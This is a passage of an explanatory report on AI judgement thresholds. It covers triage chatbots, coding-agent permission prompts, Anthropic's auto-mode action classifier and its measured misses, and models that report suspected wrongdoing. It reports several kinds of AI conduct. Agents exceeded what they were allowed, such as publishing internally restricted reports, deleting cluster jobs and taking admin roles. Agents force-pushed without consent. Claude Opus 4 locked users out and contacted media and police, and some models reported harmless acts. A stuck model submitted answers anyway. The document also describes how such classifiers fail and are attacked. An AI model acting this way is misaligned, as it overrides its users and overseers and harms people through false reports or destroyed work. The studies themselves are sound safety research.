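The results give little support for that description. The banner appeared in 17% of answers to people who had a method in mind and in 20% of answers to the others. One scenario produced all of the alerts in the first group, and another produced 23 of the 25 in the second. The alerts look erratic rather than inverted, and the researchers told the referees that they found no systematic relationship with severity. Erratic alerts are still a problem, because the banner was missing from 80 of the 96 answers to people who had a method in mind.

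Other chatbots have also handled such crises unevenly. *Large language models for late-life depression* examined 30 crisis answers from each chatbot. Of these, 40% of ChatGPT's were complete, 27% of Gemini's, and 13% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

### OpenAI's reply and a replication

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company built it for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, rather than to give a verdict on a single message. The Mount Sinai prompt did rule out such a conversation by requiring the chatbot to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask for more information.

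In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much this mattered. They gave the basic version of all 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

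| Message | Form of answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original form, with one letter | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

Every free-text miss on the rewritten messages was scored as level C. These answers typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the language models that scored the answers chose C. A physician checked two of these answers and considered both safe. Across all the rewritten vignettes, about 60% of free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a question.

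The format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. A test that uses only one format therefore can't show how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question the reference judgement, because their physician did not think emergency care was the only defensible advice for the asthma patient. If level C were acceptable for that patient, the Mount Sinai figure would fall from 52% to the 16% found for ketoacidosis. But level C is harder to defend in the asthma vignette with raised carbon dioxide, and the three Mount Sinai physicians used published asthma guidelines.

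OpenAI's objection is fair, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health does better in conversation. Real patients may leave out symptoms or misread the advice. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a model gave accurate triage advice when working alone, but much less accurate advice when members of the public supplied the information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Nobody appears to have repeated the full Mount Sinai test on a later version, although Mount Sinai plans to evaluate updates.

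In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches the medical literature. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies and over-triaged 68% of the patients who could stay at home. Comments from friends had no detectable effect on its answers. It declined to choose a level of urgency in 65 answers, all about less urgent patients without test results. Jia and colleagues counted these refusals separately from errors, because declining to guess about a mild complaint may be sensible.

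Later general-purpose models still miss urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 8% of its answers to high-risk cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 also had the lowest overall rate of recommending more urgent care than needed, so its better result on high-risk cases was not simply due to greater caution.

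### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

A test of 15 chatbots in March 2026 produced a very different pattern. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric condition and a particular risk, such as depression with self-neglect. A language model wrote a vignette for each combination at four levels of urgency, 112 in total, and a psychiatrist checked them all. Another model turned each vignette into a long message from the patient or a relative, including every relevant fact.

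The chatbots under-triaged the patient in 23 of 415 answers about emergencies, or 5.5%. As at Mount Sinai, every miss was at level C. As with the asthma patient, the chatbots sometimes recognised a severe decline in their explanations but pointed to the absence of a classic warning sign, such as suicidal intent.

The low miss rate came with frequent over-triage. The chatbots recommended care that was too urgent in 54% of answers at level A, 80% at B and 48% at C. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most, with a rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect trade-off).

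One would expect this if the chatbots judged urgency about equally well but had different implicit thresholds. Further analysis supported that explanation, because the chatbots put the vignettes in a similar order but drew the lines between levels in different places. The researchers then worked out a correction for each chatbot, such as reading its C as a B. On new messages about the same vignettes, the corrections improved accuracy without causing more emergencies to be missed. Nobody has yet shown that the corrections work on new cases.

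The two rates come from studies too different to show that chatbots handle psychiatric emergencies nearly ten times better than physical ones. Mount Sinai's 52% comes from two scenarios whose danger had to be inferred from how the illness was developing, while the psychiatric study's 5.5% comes from 28 scenarios written with enough detail to justify their urgency level. Mount Sinai tested a consumer product running on GPT-5-mini. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the underlying models directly, including the larger GPT-5.4, and told them that the task was psychiatric triage, though removing that instruction made little difference to the miss rate. Level B also meant care within a week in the psychiatric study but within weeks at Mount Sinai.

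The psychiatric figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. When 50 clinicians rated the vignettes, two of them agreed on a vignette's level only 63% of the time. The chatbots' miss rate was 8.1% on the vignettes that at least three-quarters of the clinicians rated as emergencies.

### Written rules and the model's own knowledge

Nurses who give advice by telephone don't rely only on their own sense of urgency. Many follow written guidelines, in which each question has a level of care attached. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system that uses GPT-5.2 to apply such guidelines in three steps:

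1. The model reads a nurse's note about the caller and picks one of 314 guidelines, for example the one on vomiting.
2. It answers each question in the guideline with yes or no. The questions run from the most urgent level of care to the least.
3. Ordinary software finds the first "yes" and recommends the level attached to that question.

The guidelines set the thresholds for urgency in advance, as with the temperature rules for feverish babies, so the model never determines how urgent a case is. Anyone who disagrees with a recommendation can see which answer produced it.

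On 50 scenarios, the system recommended the right level in 98%, compared with 94.4% for five experienced nurses. Two earlier methods that rely on the model's own medical knowledge scored 70% and 58% with GPT-5.2, although they sorted patients into fewer levels. Given only the guidelines' list of levels, GPT-5.2 scored 42% and recommended overly urgent care in 44% of cases. Pasting the relevant guideline into the prompt and letting the model choose raised its score to 94%. Most of the gain came from giving the model the right guideline, and a smaller part from working through the guideline's questions one by one.

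The comparison favours the written rules because the company that owns the guidelines also wrote the scenarios, and designed each one to test a particular question in a guideline. A model that has never seen the guidelines may give medically reasonable advice and still get the wrong level of urgency. On two sets of vignettes from other researchers, the system scored only 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought these vignettes gave too little detail to judge without asking the patient for more.

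The system could not ask questions and treated any symptom missing from the note as absent. That is reasonable when a trained nurse has taken the history, but dangerous when a frightened patient has typed two sentences. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can ask questions or hand the case to a nurse.

### What 26 clean cases can exclude

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (May 2026), Zhou and Li tested language models on 300 real messages from a medical advice website. The four leading models had a severe under-triage rate of zero, a perfect score on that measure of safety.

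"Severe" here means at least two levels too low, such as advising a routine appointment for a heart attack. The same four models classified only 42% to 65% of the emergencies correctly and placed the rest one level too low, recommending that a clinician review the case within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health's misses in the Mount Sinai test were also one level too low, so by this definition it too would have had no severe errors.

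The zero also rests on only 26 emergencies. If a model's true rate of severe misses is r, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through all 26 without one is

**(1 − r)²⁶.**

At a true rate of 5%, the chance of a clean result is 26%, so such a result would be unremarkable. The chance falls to 5% at a true rate of about 10.9%, so a clean result can rule out rates above roughly 11% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Clean scores from four models don't amount to 104 independent cases, because all four were tested on the same 26 messages.

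Zhou and Li give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0%, which looks far more certain. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original cases. If those cases include no severe misses, the samples can't either, so the interval is always 0% to 0%. They warn that the result does not guarantee safety in use. To rule out a severe-miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, a tester would need 299 different emergencies without a severe miss.

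There is a further problem with the labels. Two researchers settled them by revising a language model's suggestions, and no clinician reviewed them.

### Designing a vignette test

As with the 3% accounting error, a vignette test of triage should change one detail at a time. Some of the details should make a difference and others should not. Take a patient with mild asthma whose wheezing stopped after one use of an inhaler:

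| Detail changed | What the advice should do |
|---|---|
| The inhaler has stopped helping | Become more urgent |
| The patient can't finish a sentence | Become an emergency |
| A friend says it's nothing serious | Stay the same |
| The patient is Black instead of white | Stay the same |
| The patient adds a normal thyroid test | Stay the same |

Both kinds of change are necessary. A chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would pass the last three tests perfectly, because its advice would never vary.

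The correct urgency level needs to be judged again for every altered vignette. The Mount Sinai researchers removed test results from their vignettes but kept the same correct level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that someone with known diabetes would normally have a glucose reading, so removing it makes the patient unusual. A more realistic patient with ketoacidosis and no readings would be someone who doesn't yet know they have diabetes, and the right advice for that person might differ.

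The results should show under-triage and over-triage separately at each urgency level. ChatGPT Health chose the right level in 66% of the clear cases, but that figure doesn't show how often it missed emergencies and how often it referred patients needlessly.

Testers also need many different emergencies instead of many versions of a few. They can ask for a multiple-choice letter in one run and free text in another to separate bad advice from an awkward answer format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that the chatbot can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. The ketoacidosis patient's script might include a glucose reading, and testers would then check whether the chatbot asks for it and what it recommends after receiving it.

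## Coding agents that stop to ask the user

A coding agent is a language model that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on the computer, sometimes for hours at a time. It carries out its own decisions, unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice a patient can ignore. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

A coding agent may stop to ask its user for permission, such as to delete a folder, or for information, such as which of two customer databases the user meant. Users have received so many permission requests that they have stopped reading them, but in tests in early 2026, agents rarely asked for information they lacked.

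### Approving almost everything

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this by itself, because careful users would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Plans are also an imperfect comparison, because a plan can be harmless and still not be what the user wants, and rejecting one is the normal way to ask for changes.

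Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which let the agent do nearly anything without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had also allowed all commands beginning with the word "python". An agent that asks about every action can therefore lead users to turn off its prompts altogether.

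### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to measure how often people catch a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier, a second model that reviews actions in place of the user in Claude Code's "auto mode".

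People stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also counted the commands on which people and the classifier disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they offered little protection where the classifier failed.

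Early in a session, people stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles alarm fatigue in nurses, but fatigue during the session can't be the main reason for the misses, because people allowed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Some of the decline may also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

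The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own code at risk. People probably read more carefully when a mistake could destroy a week's work, but they would still have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

More importantly, the published results cover only misses. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate.

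### What the classifier judges

Manual mode decides whether to ask mainly from the type of action, so running a test and wiping a database can both produce a prompt. In auto mode, the decision depends on what the action would do. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It gives three examples from inside the company:

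- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.
- A user wanted read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains the review step by step:

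1. Ordinary software applies the user's own rules. It also allows actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later.
2. The classifier examines most other actions. It works out the real effect of a command, however the agent has packaged it, and compares that effect with more than 20 rules about what to block and a short list of exceptions.
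3. It checks whether the user authorised this particular action. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

The user's consent must be specific. According to Anthropic's documentation, writing "you can force-push" does not clear the block on a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The user must also name the branch.

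The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to classify a risky deletion as safe.

### False alarms and misses

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the action before deciding. In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

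| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage would keep about 810 harmless actions from being blocked and miss about one more dangerous action. It is worth having unless missing a dangerous action is more than about 800 times as bad as a false alarm.

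A single false alarm does little harm, because Claude usually finds another way to proceed. But auto mode pauses after 20 blocks in a session. False alarms would trigger that pause after about 235 harmless actions with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The 0.4% isn't directly comparable with the 89% from the tester study, because the two figures come from different sets of actions and Anthropic strengthened the classifier between March and August.

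In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, Claude Code's classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as consent to a force push. This error about whose decision it was differs from ChatGPT Health's, which was to misjudge the urgency of dangers it had recognised. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

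### When control returns to the user

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in the session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action it asks about.

Users can also take control earlier. They can open a list of blocked actions and approve one, or write a rule that always requires a prompt for a certain command. If they tell Claude "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes, although it may lose the instruction when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. By default, the classifier never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. To go ahead with one of these, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

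When a second agent reviews a coding agent's actions, few decisions may reach the user. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have required approval in manual mode. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This suggests a false-alarm rate below 1%, but if people approve nearly everything, their decisions are a weak standard for comparison. Some of the requests that the reviewer did not approve may have been dangerous commands that users approved without checking carefully. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

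Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. About 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

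Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, serious harm could have been equally common in both modes.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, but it paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent stress test that found more misses than Anthropic's own tests.

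The programmer Simon Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. For most other work, the evidence favours the classifier over a person who has already approved 50 prompts. The evidence that it is better than a person who carefully reads a few important prompts is much weaker.

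### Removing details from a task

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. This saves time when the agent can safely settle a detail itself, but an agent with permission for every action can still build the wrong thing.

Coding agents sometimes ask questions unprompted. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an analysis in which Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But counting pauses can't show whether it asked when it needed to. To judge that, a tester has to know what information is missing.

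Researchers at Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI, arranged this by removing the information themselves. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, started with 150 software tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could usually solve. People with expertise in the field then created three to five gaps in each task, of three types:

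- **Missing information (42%)**: the user wants a count of "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines "quick".
- **Ambiguous requests (36%)**: the user asks about countries in the Middle East, which different people would list differently.
- **Contradictory information (22%)**: the user wants statistics on northern California schools but names southern ones.

The agent must fill every gap to solve the task, and it can't find or guess what is missing. To check this, the researchers kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without help and that at least one model solved close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information.

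Most gaps in a task appear only once work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Another language model plays the user and supplies the missing detail if a question targets one of the gaps. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across both kinds of task, agents solved as many as 89% of tasks with full information but as few as 4% when they had to decide whether to ask. The table gives the figures for each kind. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

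| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The fall looks steep partly because one unfilled gap ruins the whole task, so an agent can notice most of what is missing and still fail most tasks. If an agent finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it finds all four in 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's result on database tasks.

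The models failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question for about four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but only 36% of its questions targeted a gap. Elfeki and colleagues also highlight that in nine of 20 failures in one category (45%), Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In that version of the test, Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, it did the same in eight of 20.

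### Scoring questions and silent guesses

The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of questions that target a real gap) and recall, another name for sensitivity (here, the share of gaps that the agent fills by asking):

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).**

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't make up for poor precision with high recall. Take a task with five gaps and four different agents:

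| Agent | Questions | Gaps filled | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Asks one good question | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Asks selectively | 6 | 4 | 66.7% | 80% | 72.7% |
| Asks about everything | 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |

The last agent filled as many gaps as the selective one but lost most of its score by asking needless questions. The second agent lost almost as much, despite its perfect precision, because it guessed without asking.

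The formula doesn't weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of answering a question, so it ranks the agent that asks one question above the agent that asks 50, whatever the stakes. The second agent asks 49 more questions and fills three more gaps, or about 16 extra questions per additional gap. Those 16 questions are worth asking if a wrong guess would corrupt a company's payroll, but not if it would only put a chart in the wrong colour.

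### Training on the score

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. Because Ask-F1 is only available at the end of a task, they used a reward that also gave feedback during the task. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received the share of gaps it had found as points, such as 0.8 for four out of five.

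In a task with five gaps, finding a new one earns 0.5 points, 0.3 immediately and 0.2 at the end. Asking therefore raises the expected score if the chance of finding a gap is greater than one in six. The reward also penalizes an agent that asks about everything more than Ask-F1 does. The 50-question agent above would finish with −2.6 points and the silent one with zero, so the reward ranks the silent agent higher, while Ask-F1 ranks it lower.

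Training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks, although it was not rewarded for solving them. Training on only one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other.

This is harder than the skill Qwen3.5-9B learned from fine-tuning on stated costs, because here nobody told the model that anything was missing. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer between subjects supports this conclusion, but each test used only 30 new tasks, and both kinds of task had the same simulated human and the same style of gap. Every task also contained at least three gaps, so a model that learned to expect them might ask unnecessary questions when a user's instructions are complete.

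### Newer models

Agents have improved greatly since April. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, an online ranking, listed these scores in early December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 |

The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved, not Ask-F1. They aren't directly comparable with the paper's scores, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 24% in the paper across both kinds of task. Within the ranking, the best score is now twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. The top three scores are too close to separate. Scale AI has published 200 of the 300 tasks, so some newer models may have seen them in training.

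A newer model isn't always better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3, compared with 39.7 for GPT-5.5.

The remaining failures are probably due more to missing information than to a lack of programming skill. In Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, the best agents solve about 99% of the fully specified tasks in a newer version of the software benchmark that HiL-Bench's tasks came from.

### Questions that change the program

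Another approach is to check each question before it reaches the user. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that agents left to decide for themselves when to ask often fail to ask necessary questions. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs from the same request and asks about differences in how they behave, but this produces many unnecessary questions.

The newer system first checks whether a candidate question is relevant to the request and still unanswered. It then writes programs based on different possible answers and runs them to see whether they behave differently. For example, if a user asks for a list of customers, the system may need to ask whether to include closed accounts, because the answer changes the output. It doesn't need to ask what to name a variable, because the name doesn't change anything the user would see. On a benchmark of unclear programming requests, *CONTRA*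 achieved the best balance of precision and recall among the methods compared, with agents built on four different models.

This test works well for finding questions whose answers change a program's behaviour, but the change can be trivial. Two programs behave differently if they sort a list in opposite orders or if they charge customers different amounts. An agent that has to limit its questions would still need to judge which difference matters more to the user.

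## Models that report suspected wrongdoing

A coding agent that is unsure what to do can ask its user, but a model that finds evidence of fraud in its user's files faces a harder choice because the user may be committing it. In tests, some models have contacted regulators or journalists without being asked. Experiments show that the wording of the instructions strongly affects how often they do this. There is much less evidence on whether the seriousness of the wrongdoing also affects it.

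### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

This behaviour became widely known when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model's safety document, described tests in which Claude worked for people who were doing something seriously wrong. Claude could run commands on a computer, and its system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) encouraged it to take initiative. In these tests, it often locked users out of their systems or sent evidence to the media and the police.

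Earlier models had done the same, but less readily. Anthropic thought such reporting might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if Claude had incomplete or misleading information. It advised developers to be careful with prompts that invite bold action. One of its own test prompts had told Claude to "act boldly in service of your values".

Others soon reproduced the behaviour. Simon Willison ran SnitchBench, a test based on Anthropic's example, in which a model reads the internal files of a fictional drug company. In one report Willison published, the model warned that the company had recorded at least 102 serious adverse events but was disclosing only 15, and was hiding at least 12 deaths. A commentator in O'Reilly's *Whistle blowing models* knew of no case at the time in which a model had done this outside research.

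These tests show that models can report wrongdoing, but not how serious it must be before they do. Hiding deaths from a regulator is about as serious as corporate misconduct gets, so a model that reports it might also report a padded taxi receipt, or might report nothing less serious than a death. Finding that threshold requires tests that vary the severity of the misconduct.

### Prompts, workload and alternatives

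*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) gave models office tasks with staged misconduct in the files, and recorded whether they told outsiders, such as regulators, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families. It also changed with the set-up:

| Change | Effect on outside reporting |
|---|---|
| The system prompt encourages the model to act morally | Much more |
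| The assigned task is more complex | Less |
| The model has more tools and a detailed workflow to follow | Less |

None of these changes makes the misconduct more or less serious. The third effect may still be sensible, since a model with another way to respond has less need to contact outsiders. The second is harder to defend, because fraud is just as serious when the model that finds it has a lot of other work. A company relying on such a model to catch fraud would get fewer reports from its most complicated work, where fraud may be easiest to hide.

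In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another in simulated situations. The tests gave more direct evidence that some models lack a sensible threshold for reporting. These models tried to report organisations for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that they were guided more by familiar story patterns than by a consistent aim of preventing harm. For example, a memo about secret dumping resembles the start of a whistleblower story even if the company is dumping clean water.

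A model can respond to the same case in different ways. *Why did my model do that* describes an experiment in which a model had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's documents included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product to monitor and target the population. The model sometimes added the concern to the email, sometimes refused the task and sometimes just improved the email. Testers therefore have to run each case many times, because a model that reports a concern in one run might do so every time or only a tenth of the time.

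Some tests are designed to provoke the behaviour. *Why do Generative AI Models Snitch?* (2025), a student project at Arizona State University, found whistleblowing and data leaks in a set of 100 adversarial scenarios from 25 fields. The behaviour therefore isn't limited to drug trials, but an adversarial set can't show how common it is in ordinary work.

### Severity of the crime and closeness of the offender

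*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses short vignettes in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary at one of four levels of severity. The frauds range from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000, and the assaults range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital. The offender is a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative.

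The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each prompt asked one of three questions about a case: whether it is right to report it, whether people do report it, or whether "you" report it. Variations in wording brought the total to 1,296 prompts, each requiring a yes or no and a reason.

For every model and all three questions, reporting rose with the severity of the crime and fell the closer the offender was to the witness. On average, the models answered that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases and that they themselves would report in more than 90%, but that people would report in only about half. When a best friend burgled a house, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but predicted that people would not do so, out of loyalty.

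Reporting rises with severity, as one would expect if the models apply a threshold. But if they report more than 90% of all cases, the threshold must be low. A quarter of the cases are minor, so even if every "no" concerned a minor crime, the models would still have reported more than 60% of the minor cases, which include the shove and the $20 expense claim.

It is less clear what the models' answers meant, because the question doesn't specify who would receive the report, and telling a manager about $20 is very different from telling the police. The models also didn't have to act. In the diagnosis experiments described earlier, models' stated priorities often failed to predict their decisions, so a model that answers that it would report a shove might not do so when given an email account and a task to finish.

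The finding that models put less weight on loyalty may also have a simple explanation. The prompt describes the offender as the witness's friend and then asks whether "you" report the wrongdoing. A model answering for itself has no friend to protect. For a working agent, the closest equivalent would be loyalty to its user or to the company that deployed it, which the vignettes don't test.

The study provides little evidence on whether the predictions about people are accurate. The researchers compared them with the verdicts of four annotators on 80 cases, but the annotators judged whether someone *should* report each case. All four agreed on only 61% of the cases.

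Some models call reporting right more often than they say they would report. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, a family of open models. Two of them called reporting right in 77% and 84% of cases, but said they would report in only 61% and 53%. The four versions differed in size and final training, so a developer may be able to change a model's threshold for reporting without intending to.

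### A kinder view of whistleblowers

A model may also have to judge another person's accusation, for example when an employee asks for help exposing a colleague. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how people and five models judge a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The human ratings came from two earlier samples of 125 and 742 people.

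Both groups generally thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, but they disagreed about why someone would report it. The table shows how much ratings on a six-point scale changed when the physician reported instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
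| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People suspected some hostility behind the report, while the models' answers mostly attributed it to a wish to help. Wu and Dreher did not test whether this charitable reading affects what models do, but it could lead them to accept too readily evidence that someone has invented against a rival. Every version involved the same amount of fraud, so the study doesn't measure a severity threshold.

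### Whether a model should go outside

One position is that a model should raise concerns only with the people it works for. It usually sees just a fraction of the evidence. A file that looks like a second set of accounts may be a training exercise, and the model can't go and ask a colleague. Someone could also plant a forged document to make the model accuse an innocent person, and a forgery that fools one copy of the model will probably fool the others.

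Models handle so many cases that even a small error rate can produce many false reports. Suppose a model reads the files of a million projects a year, and 100 of them contain serious fraud. It detects 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspects 0.1% of the honest projects. If it reports every suspicion to the police, they get 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 8.3%. Hospital staff find some alerts with lower precision worth checking, but a false report to the police can lead to someone losing their job as well as taking up an officer's time. In the cost rule, c is far larger for an outside report than for a message to a manager, so the same evidence may justify the message but not the report.

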